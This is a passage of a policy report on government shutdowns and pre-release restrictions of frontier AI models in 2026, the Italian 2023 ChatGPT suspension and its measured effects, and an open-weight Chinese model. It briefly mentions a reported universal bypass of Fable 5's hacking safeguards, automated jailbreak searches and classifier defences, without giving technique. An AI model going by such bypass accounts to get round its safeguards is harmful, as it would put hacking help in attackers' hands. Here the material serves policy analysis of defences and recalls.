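Britain spent the first weekend asking for an exemption. A source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, and officials indicated that they were more likely to lift the order for everyone than for one ally. They did so for Fable 5, which came back worldwide, but Mythos 5 went first to approved American organisations. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the administration was still keeping allies from the most powerful models even after the controls ended. The EU's cybersecurity agency did not begin testing Mythos 5 until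 September, after months of talks.

The interruption itself probably did these governments little harm, but they were worried to learn that it could happen. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed "overreliance on certain models" and said it is never good to have only one option, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI for its cyber defences, which would protect it against trouble at Anthropic but not against another order from Washington.

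### Ordinary developers

*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that some businesses had built the models into their daily operations, and their work stopped mid-task. These customers usually had no contractual remedy, because the government had forbidden Anthropic to provide the service.

A company could be affected without having chosen Fable 5 because, as Greenberg Traurig pointed out, some software automatically adopts a supplier's latest model. Firms with such software had to search their internal tools and sales systems for connections to Fable 5. They also had to check whether their promises to customers, data rules or industry regulations required a review before they sent the work to another model. For a hospital or a bank, that check may take longer than changing the code.

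Individual subscribers lost less. Their plans included Fable 5 for fewer days than Anthropic had first offered, according to TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days*. After 7 July, they had to buy usage credits to use it.

### What limited the damage

The outage was longer for some users than for others.

| Users | Model | Time without it |
|---|---|---|
| Approved American organisations | Mythos 5 | At least 14 days, until 26 June |
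| Users of Anthropic's own apps and platform | Fable 5 | About 18 days, until 1 July |
| Customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds | Fable 5 | Possibly longer; Anthropic promised only to hurry |
| Other Glasswing partners, including those abroad | Mythos 5 | Longer; Anthropic was still negotiating their access on 30 June |

Fable 5 was unusually easy to lose because users had had only three days to come to depend on it and could still use Claude Opus 4.8, the best public Claude model until 9 June. Developers who had set up Opus 4.8 as the fallback for blocked requests already had a working substitute.

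Later spending data suggest that most business customers never relied heavily on Fable 5. It made up 6% of the tokens (units of text) that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on its models, according to the AI Index of Ramp, a company that tracks its customers' spending (Nolan, 2026, *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*). People may have used Fable 5 less because they feared losing it again, but Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, blamed the price.

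### Pulling an established model

The other 94% of those tokens went to Anthropic's other models. Stamos told Hendrix that if Opus 4.8 disappeared, it would cause "Sev1s across the world", meaning failures of the most urgent kind, with company systems going down all over the place. He gave three reasons:

- Most companies have no software that automatically switches to another supplier when a model fails.
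- Those that can switch have mostly not tested what happens when they do.
- They have not adapted their prompts to the substitute.

Instructions written for one model may not work with another. For example, an insurer might use a model to read claims and pass the date, amount and type of damage to a payment program. Its engineers may have spent months rewording the instructions until the answers nearly always came out in the right form. Given the same instructions, a different model, even one that is better overall, might add a sentence of explanation that the payment program can't read, or leave a field blank where the old one made a sensible guess. The extra sentence would stop the system, so somebody would notice, but the blank field could cause wrong payments for weeks.

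Stamos's estimate is a guess by an experienced engineer who was campaigning against the order, and he offered no survey of how many companies have fallbacks. The mechanism seems right, though, and it means the June outage is a poor guide to how much a later recall would harm customers. The outage doesn't show that customers can cope with losing a model for three weeks, because hardly anyone had built on this one yet.

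### Whether customers left

Analysts expected the shutdown to make American models less attractive. The research firm Gartner warned that "unpredictable government interventions" were now an operational risk for customers, Axios reported. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told Gordon that companies and governments would look at non-American models until Washington clarified its criteria. Stamos cited the security engineer Niels Provos, who thought companies would now keep an open-weight model as a backup. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Ban Forces AI Investors to Reckon With Political Risk* (2026) made a similar point about investors.

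Chinese companies saw the shutdown as an opportunity. Z.ai, which released an open-weight model a few days later, wrote that frontier intelligence should not be something that can be withdrawn at any moment. Its shares rose more than 30% in a day, though the new model could explain much of the rise.

The available data show no sign that American businesses left Anthropic. Nolan reports that 43.5% of businesses in Ramp's index paid for Anthropic's models in July, up 1.1 percentage points from June, the largest gain of any supplier. OpenAI gained 0.23 points, to 39.7%. The share of AI-buying businesses using platforms that offer open-weight and Chinese models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July, but Kharazian found that this had not yet reduced spending on OpenAI or Anthropic.

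Use of Chinese models had also been rising well before June. Park reports in *Chinese AI Models Now Capture Up to 46% of US Enterprise Token* that they had accounted for at least 30% of business tokens every week since early February on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models. The average over the previous twelve months was 11%. Price alone is enough to explain this. Gordon puts the cost of a million output tokens at $3.48 for DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 for Fable 5.

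Two companies publicly moved some work to Chinese open-weight models that summer. Thomson Reuters switched document review from Claude to a model derived from Alibaba's Qwen, and the legal-technology firm Harvey built a model on Moonshot's Kimi K3. Thomson Reuters' technology chief attributed the change to cost and specialisation, and neither company seems to have mentioned the shutdown.

There are no good data on customers abroad, who had the most reason to leave. CEPA, a think tank, claims that European and Asian customers are now turning to less erratic suppliers, but gives no figures. Ramp's data cover only its own customers, and OpenRouter attracts people who like to compare models. A company may also have bought a backup without cancelling anything, which would barely show up in either dataset until the next shutdown.

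If customers do move to open-weight models, the effect on safety is mostly indirect. Attackers can download these models regardless of who else uses them, but the move shifts money from developers that a government can still influence to developers whose models nobody can recall.

### The argument for sovereign capability

Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, treat the shutdown as a problem of national defence. In their August paper they argue as follows:

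1. Frontier models are becoming important to cyber defence.
2. The country where a model's developer is based can withdraw it within days, even from allies.
3. A country that depends on foreign models may therefore lose part of its defences while its attackers keep theirs.
4. The obvious remedy is to build such models at home, but very few countries can.

The last step in the paper's argument is about cost. The paper cites estimates that the price of training a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power. It therefore recommends cheaper kinds of independence, such as running open-weight models on a country's own computers, sharing facilities with neighbours, training and keeping skilled people, and negotiating guarantees of access with the governments that host the developers.

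Woodward and Rogoyski's best historical parallel is GPS. The United States kept the ability to deny the signal in a crisis, and Russia, China and even Europe, a US ally, spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a promise of access is never fully credible. This undercuts their own proposal for guarantees between governments, since Washington could break a guarantee in an emergency, when allies would need it most. A guarantee could still help by forcing officials to consult allies before cutting off access.

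The third step is the doubtful one, at least for now. Woodward and Rogoyski admit that the danger is "prospective rather than immediate", because most successful break-ins still exploit basic failings such as unpatched systems. A government that lost Mythos 5 for a month but kept its software up to date was probably safer than one that kept Mythos 5 but let its software go out of date. Woodward and Rogoyski also warn that China could restrict its future models, so Chinese open-weight releases are insurance only while they continue. A country would keep the copies it had already downloaded, but these would soon fall behind newer models.

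### Exemptions, notice and a staged shutdown

The government could have made the June shutdown less harmful in several ways, and the security cost of each depends on what officials feared.

Exempting the UK AI Security Institute would have had almost no downside. The institute belongs to a close ally, already had access, and was looking for the same weaknesses that worried US officials. Exempting all the vetted Mythos 5 users would have spared defenders the most disruption but carried some risk. One report, which Tech Policy Press called single-sourced, suggested that a China-linked group had got into Mythos. If it had, a blanket exemption would have left the group's access open. A short list of trusted organisations, like the one Lutnick approved on 26 June, would have avoided most of that risk.

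An exemption for the whole British public was less practical, because Anthropic had no reliable way to check who was British.

Advance notice would have helped developers more than defenders. With even one working day, a company could have found its connections to Fable 5, switched them to Opus 4.8 and checked the results. But an attacker with the bypass could also have kept using it that day, and every other attacker would have learned from the announcement that they had little time left.

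The invented figures from the start of the report illustrate the tradeoff in giving users notice. If there is a 5% chance that the bypass is universal, leaving the model on does about 2.4 units of expected harm a day and switching it off does 1.7, so a day's notice adds about 0.7 units. Notice is worthwhile if preparation spares users more harm than that over the whole outage, and 0.7 units is only 6% of the harm from one week of downtime. If officials know the bypass is universal, a day's notice adds about 41 units, which is more than three weeks of downtime would cause, and no amount of preparation justifies it. Downtime does far more harm when the model is established, so notice is worth more.

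An open letter from security leaders called for rules that give developers time to fix a problem and restrict models no more than safety requires. That approach suits a narrow bypass, but a rule could let officials skip the waiting period when they have evidence that a bypass is broad or that attackers are already using it.

In a staged shutdown, Anthropic could have restricted the dangerous use first by sending every request involving code to Opus 4.8 and leaving Fable 5 running for everything else. Lawyers could still have used Fable 5 to draft documents, while Legion's programmers would have had to use the older model. This would have relied on a filter just after somebody had got past one, but recognising code is easier than telling a defender's request from an attacker's. If testers had also got hacking help through the cruder filter, officials could have ordered the full shutdown with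 much better evidence.

Customers can also prepare before any order arrives by regularly running part of their work on a second model and checking the answers. This reduces the notice they need without giving attackers extra time. The testing costs money, and the backup should come from a different supplier, preferably in a different country, if it is meant to protect against governments as well as technical faults.

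## GPT-5.6: a restriction before release instead of a recall

On 25 June 2026, while both Anthropic models were still offline, news broke that the White House had asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The request came from two White House offices, one headed by National Cyber Director Cairncross and the other responsible for science and technology policy. They wanted only a small set of government-approved partners to have the model while the administration worked out how to test new models.

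### The two-week preview

OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave GPT-5.6 to a few "trusted partners" whose names it had shared with the government. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts their number at around 20. OpenAI's executives could not explain how the White House approved customers, but they told WIRED that the company sent the government a list and got feedback. TechSpot reported that the administration hoped the delay would let intelligence agencies spot threats before criminals and hostile governments got the model.

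OpenAI explained in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it complied because it thought a limited start was the surest way to a wide release within weeks, and because it wanted to help the administration develop a repeatable process for later models. But it did not want restricted releases to become the "long-term default", because they keep the best tools from ordinary users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used the words "Bad news" to open his own announcement.

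OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, as Fortune (2026) noted. The Commerce Department had just forced a competitor to switch off two models, so OpenAI knew what might follow a refusal.

Officials had some reason to be careful with GPT-5.6. Sol, the largest of its three sizes, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, while writing only about a third as much text. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous to sell. In tests on Firefox and Chromium, the open-source basis of Google's Chrome, Sol found flaws and some of the building blocks of an exploit but did not produce a complete attack on its own. OpenAI therefore placed it below the "Critical" level on its scale for hacking risk.

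The case for holding back the two smaller models, Terra and Luna, was weaker. OpenAI says Terra performs about as well as GPT-5.5, which anyone could already use. But OpenAI also reported that all three models got much better at hacking tasks when they had more time to reason, so releasing Terra and Luna may still have added some risk.

OpenAI had put a lot of work into the safeguards by then. Classifiers check an answer while the model is writing it, and in higher-risk cases they can pause it until a larger model has read the whole conversation. OpenAI had also used over 700,000 GPU-hours, about 80 years on a single chip, for an automated search for universal jailbreaks.

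CAISI then tested the model, and OpenAI staff met officials. Axios reported that by 7 July the administration had approved a wide launch, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after talks with the administration and called the government's technical abilities "impressive".

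His praise is weak evidence, since OpenAI will want the same officials' goodwill for its next model. There also seems to be no public list of the changes, so outsiders can't tell whether they made the model safer. FAR.AI's July test, in which Sol's safeguards withstood the attacks, suggests that the safeguards were good soon after launch, but it doesn't show that the two weeks were the reason.

### Executive Order 14409

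The administration was already building a more formal process when it approached OpenAI. President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It gave several agencies 60 days to set up a system that works roughly like this:

1. Officials develop a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking, and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model".
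2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on meets that definition. The director of the National Security Agency decides, after consulting other officials.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early, partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

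Under the text of the order, the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, although people often describe them as a period before public release. The order does not limit how long the public waits after the partners get access. According to IAPP, an earlier draft that Trump did not sign allowed 90 days.

Developers can decline to hand over a model but may still be given the label. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, complained that the NSA applies it using a test "you can't see or contest" (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2026). The order lets officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so officials decide whether to share them.

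The order also provides that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This stops officials from reading a licensing power into that section, but another clause expressly preserves their powers under other laws. Lutnick relied on export-control law when he acted against Anthropic ten days later. He probably did not breach the order, but his action made the disclaimer much less reassuring to developers.

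Just Security argued that a real licensing requirement would need a statute, which the order does not cite, and that the courts would quickly block a requirement without one.

### The secret framework

The agencies had until 1 August to finish the framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, and a White House official said the agencies then met the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials told a handful of companies that they would not publish the framework. Semafor reported that officials also planned a public event to promote it.

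Most of what is known about the framework comes from people who attended briefings. They told Axios that it covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, but that nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art". The framework leaves out open-weight models, although The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported a day later that the administration was considering adding them. Axios reported in September that even the participating companies were more or less working from memory. The same report found no process for telling the public about incidents that models cause before their release.

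Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The information it wanted included the names of participating companies and the legal authority for the scheme (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right had also called for publication.

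The government sent Protect Democracy 132 pages in mid-September. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the pages revealed the framework only "very partly". On 30 October the government refused to hand over anything more. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials had withheld key documents despite a September agreement with the group.

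The refusal came with an index of the 30 withheld records, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises:

- **The framework.** It is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".
- **The legal basis.** The only record the government cites for this is a draft executive order from 24 May.
- **The trusted partners.** Officials sent 28 messages to AI companies between 25 June and 17 September, naming partners they had cleared to use a covered model before release.

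The messages began the day before OpenAI's preview and continued for twelve weeks, so officials were still clearing customers well after GPT-5.6 came out, even though OpenAI did not want this practice as a default. The index does not show how many models the messages concern.

The government is withholding the framework partly under the exemption for national security, which covers only properly classified information. But in August an official told reporters that the framework was unclassified, though this did not oblige the administration to "broadcast" it, according to The Next Web. Perhaps officials have classified some of the framework since then, or the official was wrong. The government also relies on the exemption for internal deliberations, which normally fits drafts better than a finished policy.

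In *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) was still asking which models the framework covers, who may read it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. These questions had no public answers by early November.

### Licensing without rules

Adam Conner argues against the new system in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He says the administration now sets the standard a model must meet, chooses who gets it early and decides when the public may have it. Together these steps have the same effect as a licence, although none of them is one. He says companies comply because they have seen what happened to Anthropic. A source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) similarly said the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the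 government's "good graces".

Conner worries most about favouritism. Officials could let the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic one, use a new model before an election, or hold up one company's model while approving a competitor's. Conner offers no evidence that they have done either, but outsiders could not find out if they had, because the lists of partners are secret.

Critics on the right say similar things. Adam Thierer of R Street told Semafor that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The Cato Institute pointed out that a secret review also fails people who worry about AI safety, since they cannot tell whether a model passed because it was safe or because its maker had political connections. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on releases could slow American companies and help Chinese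 ones. A thirteen-day delay is short, but unpredictable delays make it harder for companies to plan.

"De facto licensing" seems a fair description of what the largest American developers face. OpenAI could have launched on 26 June without breaking any published rule, but it had good reason to think Commerce would respond. The term fits smaller developers less well, because a company cannot apply for approval if it does not know whether it needs it, and Fortune (2026) reported that much of the industry does not know the thresholds.

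### Review before release as overdue

Many of the critics want more testing. Allen wrote that frontier models should be "rigorously tested for safety and security". Conner accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model, with disclosure and a right to go to court. Saif Khan, a technology adviser under Biden, complained to Politico of a "vibes-based system", as quoted by PYMNTS. He blamed the administration for dismissing the risks earlier, which he said had left it without the experts it needed.

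The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) was more positive and called the classified tests and closer work with industry important steps. Amodei had argued for more than the order provides. In an essay that Rozenshtein quotes, he wrote that the government should be able to block a model if outside testers find unacceptable risks, and that this power should come with protection against political favouritism.

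The James Madison Institute had argued in May that a formal checkpoint before release was unnecessary. It pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had let government testers try their models before release since 2024, and warned that a formal checkpoint would eventually become a political tool. That fear is reasonable, given how the administration has treated Anthropic. But testers with access but no power to delay a launch can run out of time, as the UK AI Security Institute did with Fable 5.

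### How much needs to be secret

There are good reasons to classify the test itself. A published set of hacking tasks would show attackers what the best models can do, and a developer could train a model to score just under the threshold. Even a strong critic of the framework, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but that there is "no good reason to hide how the program works".

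The order itself supports the distinction. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) points out that the order calls for only the benchmarking to be classified and does not treat the 30-day window or the choice of partners as secret. Defenders of the secrecy have cited national security and said the document is still evolving. The second reason is weak, because officials can publish a policy and revise it later.

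Tech Policy Press suggested keeping the tests classified but publishing a rough screening rule, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. A rule that officials review any model able to break into a fully patched browser unaided, for example, would be very informative to developers but almost useless to attackers.

In June, however, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised by Gizmodo.

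### Holding a model back compared with recalling it

| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What officials did | Sent an export-control letter that threatened penalties | Made a request |
| What worried them | A reported bypass | The model's abilities |
| Who could use it meanwhile | No customers | About 20 approved organisations |
| How long the public waited | About 18 days | 13 days |
| Who lost out | People already using it | People who would have used it |

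Holding a model back before release does less harm than recalling it because nobody has built anything on it yet. In the invented figures used earlier, a recall did 12 units of harm a week. If 9 of those come from interrupting existing work and 3 from going without the model's benefits, holding back an unreleased model does only 3 units of harm a week. A delay is worthwhile if the chance of a universal bypass is above about 0.34%, compared with 3.4% for a recall.

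With such a low bar, officials could justify delaying almost every powerful model. Ten two-week delays would do 60 units of harm in total, more than the 36 units from one three-week recall. The delays would still be worthwhile if testing found one universal bypass that attackers would otherwise have used for two days, because that use would do about 86 units of harm. If the testers find nothing, or officials use the time for something other than testing, the public gains nothing from the wait.

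Testers will also miss some flaws. Amazon's researchers found their bypass within about two days of Fable 5's launch, even though the safeguards had been through months of work and attacks by several outside teams. A preview for trusted partners is unlikely to catch such a flaw, because the partners have little reason to attack the model. They are more likely to notice when the safeguards block legitimate work, which OpenAI also wanted to learn about. Many more people try to break a model once it is public, so a government that reviews every model in advance will still sometimes have to decide whether to recall one.

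Officials have more leverage over a company before a launch. The company earns nothing from the new model while it waits, and it may accept changes just so that it can release the model. Few other people will complain, because they have never had the model. After the June order, security experts protested, Britain asked for an exemption and Legion sued. Somebody who wanted GPT-5.6 in those two weeks had no order to challenge in court. If officials meant to punish a company or favour its competitor, a quiet request would suit them better than a recall.

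The framework reportedly exempts open-weight models, even though the review before release is the last chance to stop a dangerous one. If reviewers miss a problem in a hosted model, a later filter or recall can still limit the damage.

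## Italy's suspension of ChatGPT in 2023

At the end of March 2023, three years before the order against Anthropic, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, restricted OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT because of how the company handled personal data, and users in Italy lost access. The Garante did not allege a dangerous capability, so the case is a poor guide to when such a capability justifies a recall. It is more useful for assessing how a recall affects users, because two economists measured what happened to Italian programmers' work.

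### The order and its reasons

The Garante used a power under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, to temporarily limit what OpenAI could do with Italian users' data. The order of 30 March took effect as soon as OpenAI received it and gave the company 20 days to explain how it was complying, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. OpenAI responded by blocking users in Italy. Altman wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023).

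As in Anthropic's case, the order had a broader effect than its wording, because a chatbot cannot answer a question without processing what the user types. But OpenAI blocked ChatGPT only in Italy.

The Garante published its reasons straight away. They appear in its announcement, reprinted in CR-online's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA*, and again in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024):

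- OpenAI did not properly inform people that it was collecting their data, whether or not they used ChatGPT.
- It had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models.
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people.
- OpenAI did not check users' ages, although the service was meant for people over 13, so children could get unsuitable answers.

The announcement also mentioned a data breach, reported on 20 March, that had affected users' conversations and subscribers' payment details.

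The Garante was less open about why it had to act that day. The lawyer Carlo Blengino, in a mailing-list post quoted by Benedetto (2023), complained that the authority's president had signed the order alone, citing extreme urgency without explaining it. His complaint was reasonable, since most of the alleged violations were already months old. The full board ratified the order on 8 April. Italians could at least see what OpenAI was accused of, whereas Anthropic's customers had to piece together the June 2026 allegations from leaks.

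### The conditions for return

OpenAI offered to meet the Garante on 3 April, talked to its board by video two days later, and then asked it to lift the order. The board set nine conditions on 11 April. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) lists them in full, and OpenAI had to meet the first seven by 30 April:

1. Publish a notice explaining how it uses personal data for training and what rights people have, including people who have never used ChatGPT.
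2. Give people in Italy a tool for objecting to the use of data about them that OpenAI got from third parties.
3. Give them a tool for correcting false personal information in ChatGPT's answers or, if correction is technically impossible, for having their data erased.
4. Show users the notice before they sign up, and show it to existing users when they first return.
5. Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on their consent or on the company's "legitimate interest" instead.
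6. If it chooses legitimate interest, let users object to such training.
7. Ask everyone connecting from Italy for their age, and turn away anyone who gives an age under 18.

OpenAI could meet the other two conditions after ChatGPT was back. It had to start an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May. It also had to submit a plan for real age checks by 31 May and start the checks by 30 September. Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), a press release of 12 April, set out the conditions in plain language for the public.

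ChatGPT returned on 28 April, two days before the deadline and four weeks after OpenAI had blocked it. OpenAI had added an information page for users and non-users (Lewis Silkin, *At the speed of AI*, 2023), as well as an online opt-out form and a "welcome back" page for Italians with links to the new notices (Privacy Laws & Business, *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*). It made many of the changes across Europe. A company spokesman told ANSA (*ChatGPT available in Italy again*, 2023) that OpenAI had "met or clarified" the Garante's objections, which suggests it had answered some of them with explanations.

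The conditions worked partly because they were modest. OpenAI did not have to retrain its models or delete everything it had collected from the web. The lack of a legal basis for that collection was probably the most serious charge, but the Garante left that question to a longer investigation. A 12-year-old could get past the new age gate by typing a false age, so the children the Garante was worried about were not much safer on 28 April than a month earlier.

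Even so, OpenAI knew twelve days after the order exactly what it had to do, and anyone could check whether it had met most of the requirements by visiting its website. Commerce never published a comparable list for Anthropic. Such a list would have been harder to write, because testers can confirm in a minute that a form exists but may need weeks to test how well a safeguard resists attack.

### The first study of programmers

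In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, economists at Monash University in Australia, used the suspension as a natural experiment. They compared programmers in Italy with programmers in Austria and France, where ChatGPT was still available. Their data came from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. GitHub records the time of every public action.

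The study used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in Italy with the change in other countries. Suppose that 24 of every 100 programmers in each country posted code on a typical day before the block, and that afterwards the number fell to 22 in Italy and 23 elsewhere. Something other than the block, perhaps the approach of Easter, caused the drop of 1 elsewhere and probably affected Italy too. Subtracting that drop from Italy's drop of 2 leaves 1 programmer in every 100 as the estimated effect of the block. This estimate is right only if, without the block, the number in Italy would have changed by as much as it did elsewhere.

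The sample had 8,193 people, 1,786 of them in Italy. The main measure was whether a person published a release, a version of a program ready for others to install. Among people who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile, the chance of a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points over the first two working days, about half the average of 2.4%.

The abstract's claim that the output of Italian developers "decreased by around 50%" is much broader than this result, and the paper's evidence does not support it. Total activity and two broader measures of code contributions showed no statistically significant change, and people who listed no organisation showed no effect on any measure. About 960 Italians in the sample listed an organisation, so the 50% decrease amounts to roughly a dozen fewer people publishing a release each day. The effect had disappeared by the next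 three working days.

Some evidence suggests that the drop was real. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no change in activities that ChatGPT does not help with, such as adding members to a project. They suspected that programmers had lost time looking for ways around the block, which would explain the quick recovery, but they could not observe how programmers spent their days.

### The second study

A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced the paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). They studied 36,358 people, added Spain to the comparison group, and compared the four working days before the block with the four after it. They counted people as experienced if their GitHub accounts dated from before 2017, which is a rough measure because experienced people may open new accounts.

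They found no significant effect on overall output. The main results for the two groups were:

| Group | Measure | Average | Estimated effect of the block | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | Posted or proposed code that day | 23.2% | +2.2 points | 0.085 |
| Less experienced | Share of proposed changes that project owners accepted | 2.6% | +1.2 points | under 0.001 |
| Experienced | Posted or proposed code that day | 22.5% | −0.2 points | 0.999 |
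| Experienced | Closed an issue (a bug report or task) that day | 2.0% | −0.8 points | 0.110 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the block had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. The acceptance figures are low because most people have no proposal decided on a given day.

Less experienced programmers seem to have done slightly more and better work without ChatGPT. Experienced programmers may have closed fewer issues, but that result is weak. In a smaller analysis that compared people working on the same project, experienced Italians also produced less.

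Kreitmeir and Raschky attribute their finding to ChatGPT's coding advice, which was often wrong in ways beginners were bad at noticing. They cite an experiment in which 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions were incorrect, and participants overlooked the errors 39% of the time. They also consider that ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction.

The result for less experienced Italians may be partly a rebound. Their acceptance rate had dropped by 0.6 points relative to the other countries in the week before the block, though that drop was only weakly significant. The overall results also depend on an assumption about underlying trends. Without it, the rise in total output becomes significant and the fall in closed issues across the whole sample disappears. Eight days of data are too few to tell easily which version is right.

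The second paper counts releases only as part of a broader measure, so it neither confirms nor refutes the earlier 50% figure. That figure should not be used as an estimate of the losses a recall causes.

### What the studies can tell us about 2026

The studies show that a sudden withdrawal can affect groups of users in opposite directions, and that an average can hide this. They also suggest that people adapt within days when they have other ways to do the work, and Italian programmers had plenty. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, remained available, and ChatGPT was only four months old, so programmers still remembered how to work without it.

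The size of the effects in 2023 does not apply to 2026. In 2023 a programmer typed a question into ChatGPT and copied what was useful from the answer. By 2026 companies had built models into their own software and left them running unattended for hours, so a recall could stop the work entirely instead of just slowing someone down. The apparent gain for beginners probably does not apply either, because it depended on a model that was wrong about half the time. A beginner who has always relied on a good model might be unable to do the work without it.

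The data in both studies also end within days of the block, so they cannot show the effects of a month-long outage or whether customers switch suppliers permanently. Repeating the studies now would be harder because AI agents also post code to GitHub, and a fall in activity could mean that the agents had stopped while people were working as much as before.

### Getting around a national block

Many Italians tried to regain access to ChatGPT. Google searches about VPNs, which disguise a user's location, jumped in Italy on the first working day after the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated that searches were 52.2 percentage points higher that day, and 20.6 higher on average over the week, than trends in other EU countries would predict. These are points on Google's scaled index of interest in a topic, not shares of all searches.

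A search shows only interest, so the researchers also looked at Tor, a free network that hides where a user is connecting from. Use of Tor's ordinary entry points barely changed, but use of its "bridges", which are unlisted and harder for a website to block, rose by about 9.4% over the week. The researchers had no daily figures for actual use of VPNs, which were probably the more popular way around the block.

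Evasion matters much less for privacy than for security. If a national block keeps out 95 of every 100 users, it mostly protects privacy, because those 95 stop giving OpenAI their data and the other 5 have chosen to share theirs. But it may not stop any attackers, since they could easily all be among the 5 who took the trouble to get around it. Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many organisations forbid VPNs and Tor on their machines, so a national block most affects people who follow their employer's rules, including corporate security teams.

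### The fine, the court ruling and DeepSeek

The Garante finished its investigation at the end of 2024 and fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and had not been open enough about it, according to AP's *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. OpenAI called the fine "disproportionate". The Garante also ordered a six-month information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet (Garante Privacy, 2024).

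On 18 March 2026, a court in Rome annulled the Garante's entire 2024 decision. OpenAI had challenged that decision, not the suspension (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) reports that the court ruled on a single point of jurisdiction and never examined whether OpenAI had broken privacy law. The ruling therefore left the Garante's main accusation unsettled three years after ChatGPT's month-long suspension in Italy.

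The suspension had more effect than the fine. The Cross-Border Data Forum credits it with producing, within weeks, concrete changes to a product used by hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI had a reason to act quickly because it wanted its Italian users back, whereas it could fight a fine in court while continuing business as usual.

That leverage depends on the company. OpenAI offered to meet the Garante within days, and ChatGPT was back in Italy in four weeks. A developer that cares less about the Italian market or European privacy law may stay banned. In 2025 the Garante issued an order against the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and the Cross-Border Data Forum, writing after OpenAI's fine was overturned, described the ban as "continuing". DeepSeek's models are also open-weight, so the ban does not stop Italians from running their own copies.

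## Kimi K3: a capable model that cannot be recalled

On 16 July 2026, two weeks after Fable 5 came back, the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reported that the company did so under a restrictive licence. K3 was better at hacking than any open-weight model available in June. Nobody can take it away from attackers now, so it shows how much a recall of a closed model like Fable 5 can achieve.

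### Why nobody can recall published weights

A company that hosts a model can filter its answers, ban users or switch it off. But anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model on their own machine and pass copies to others. If Moonshot deleted its files, the existing copies would still work.

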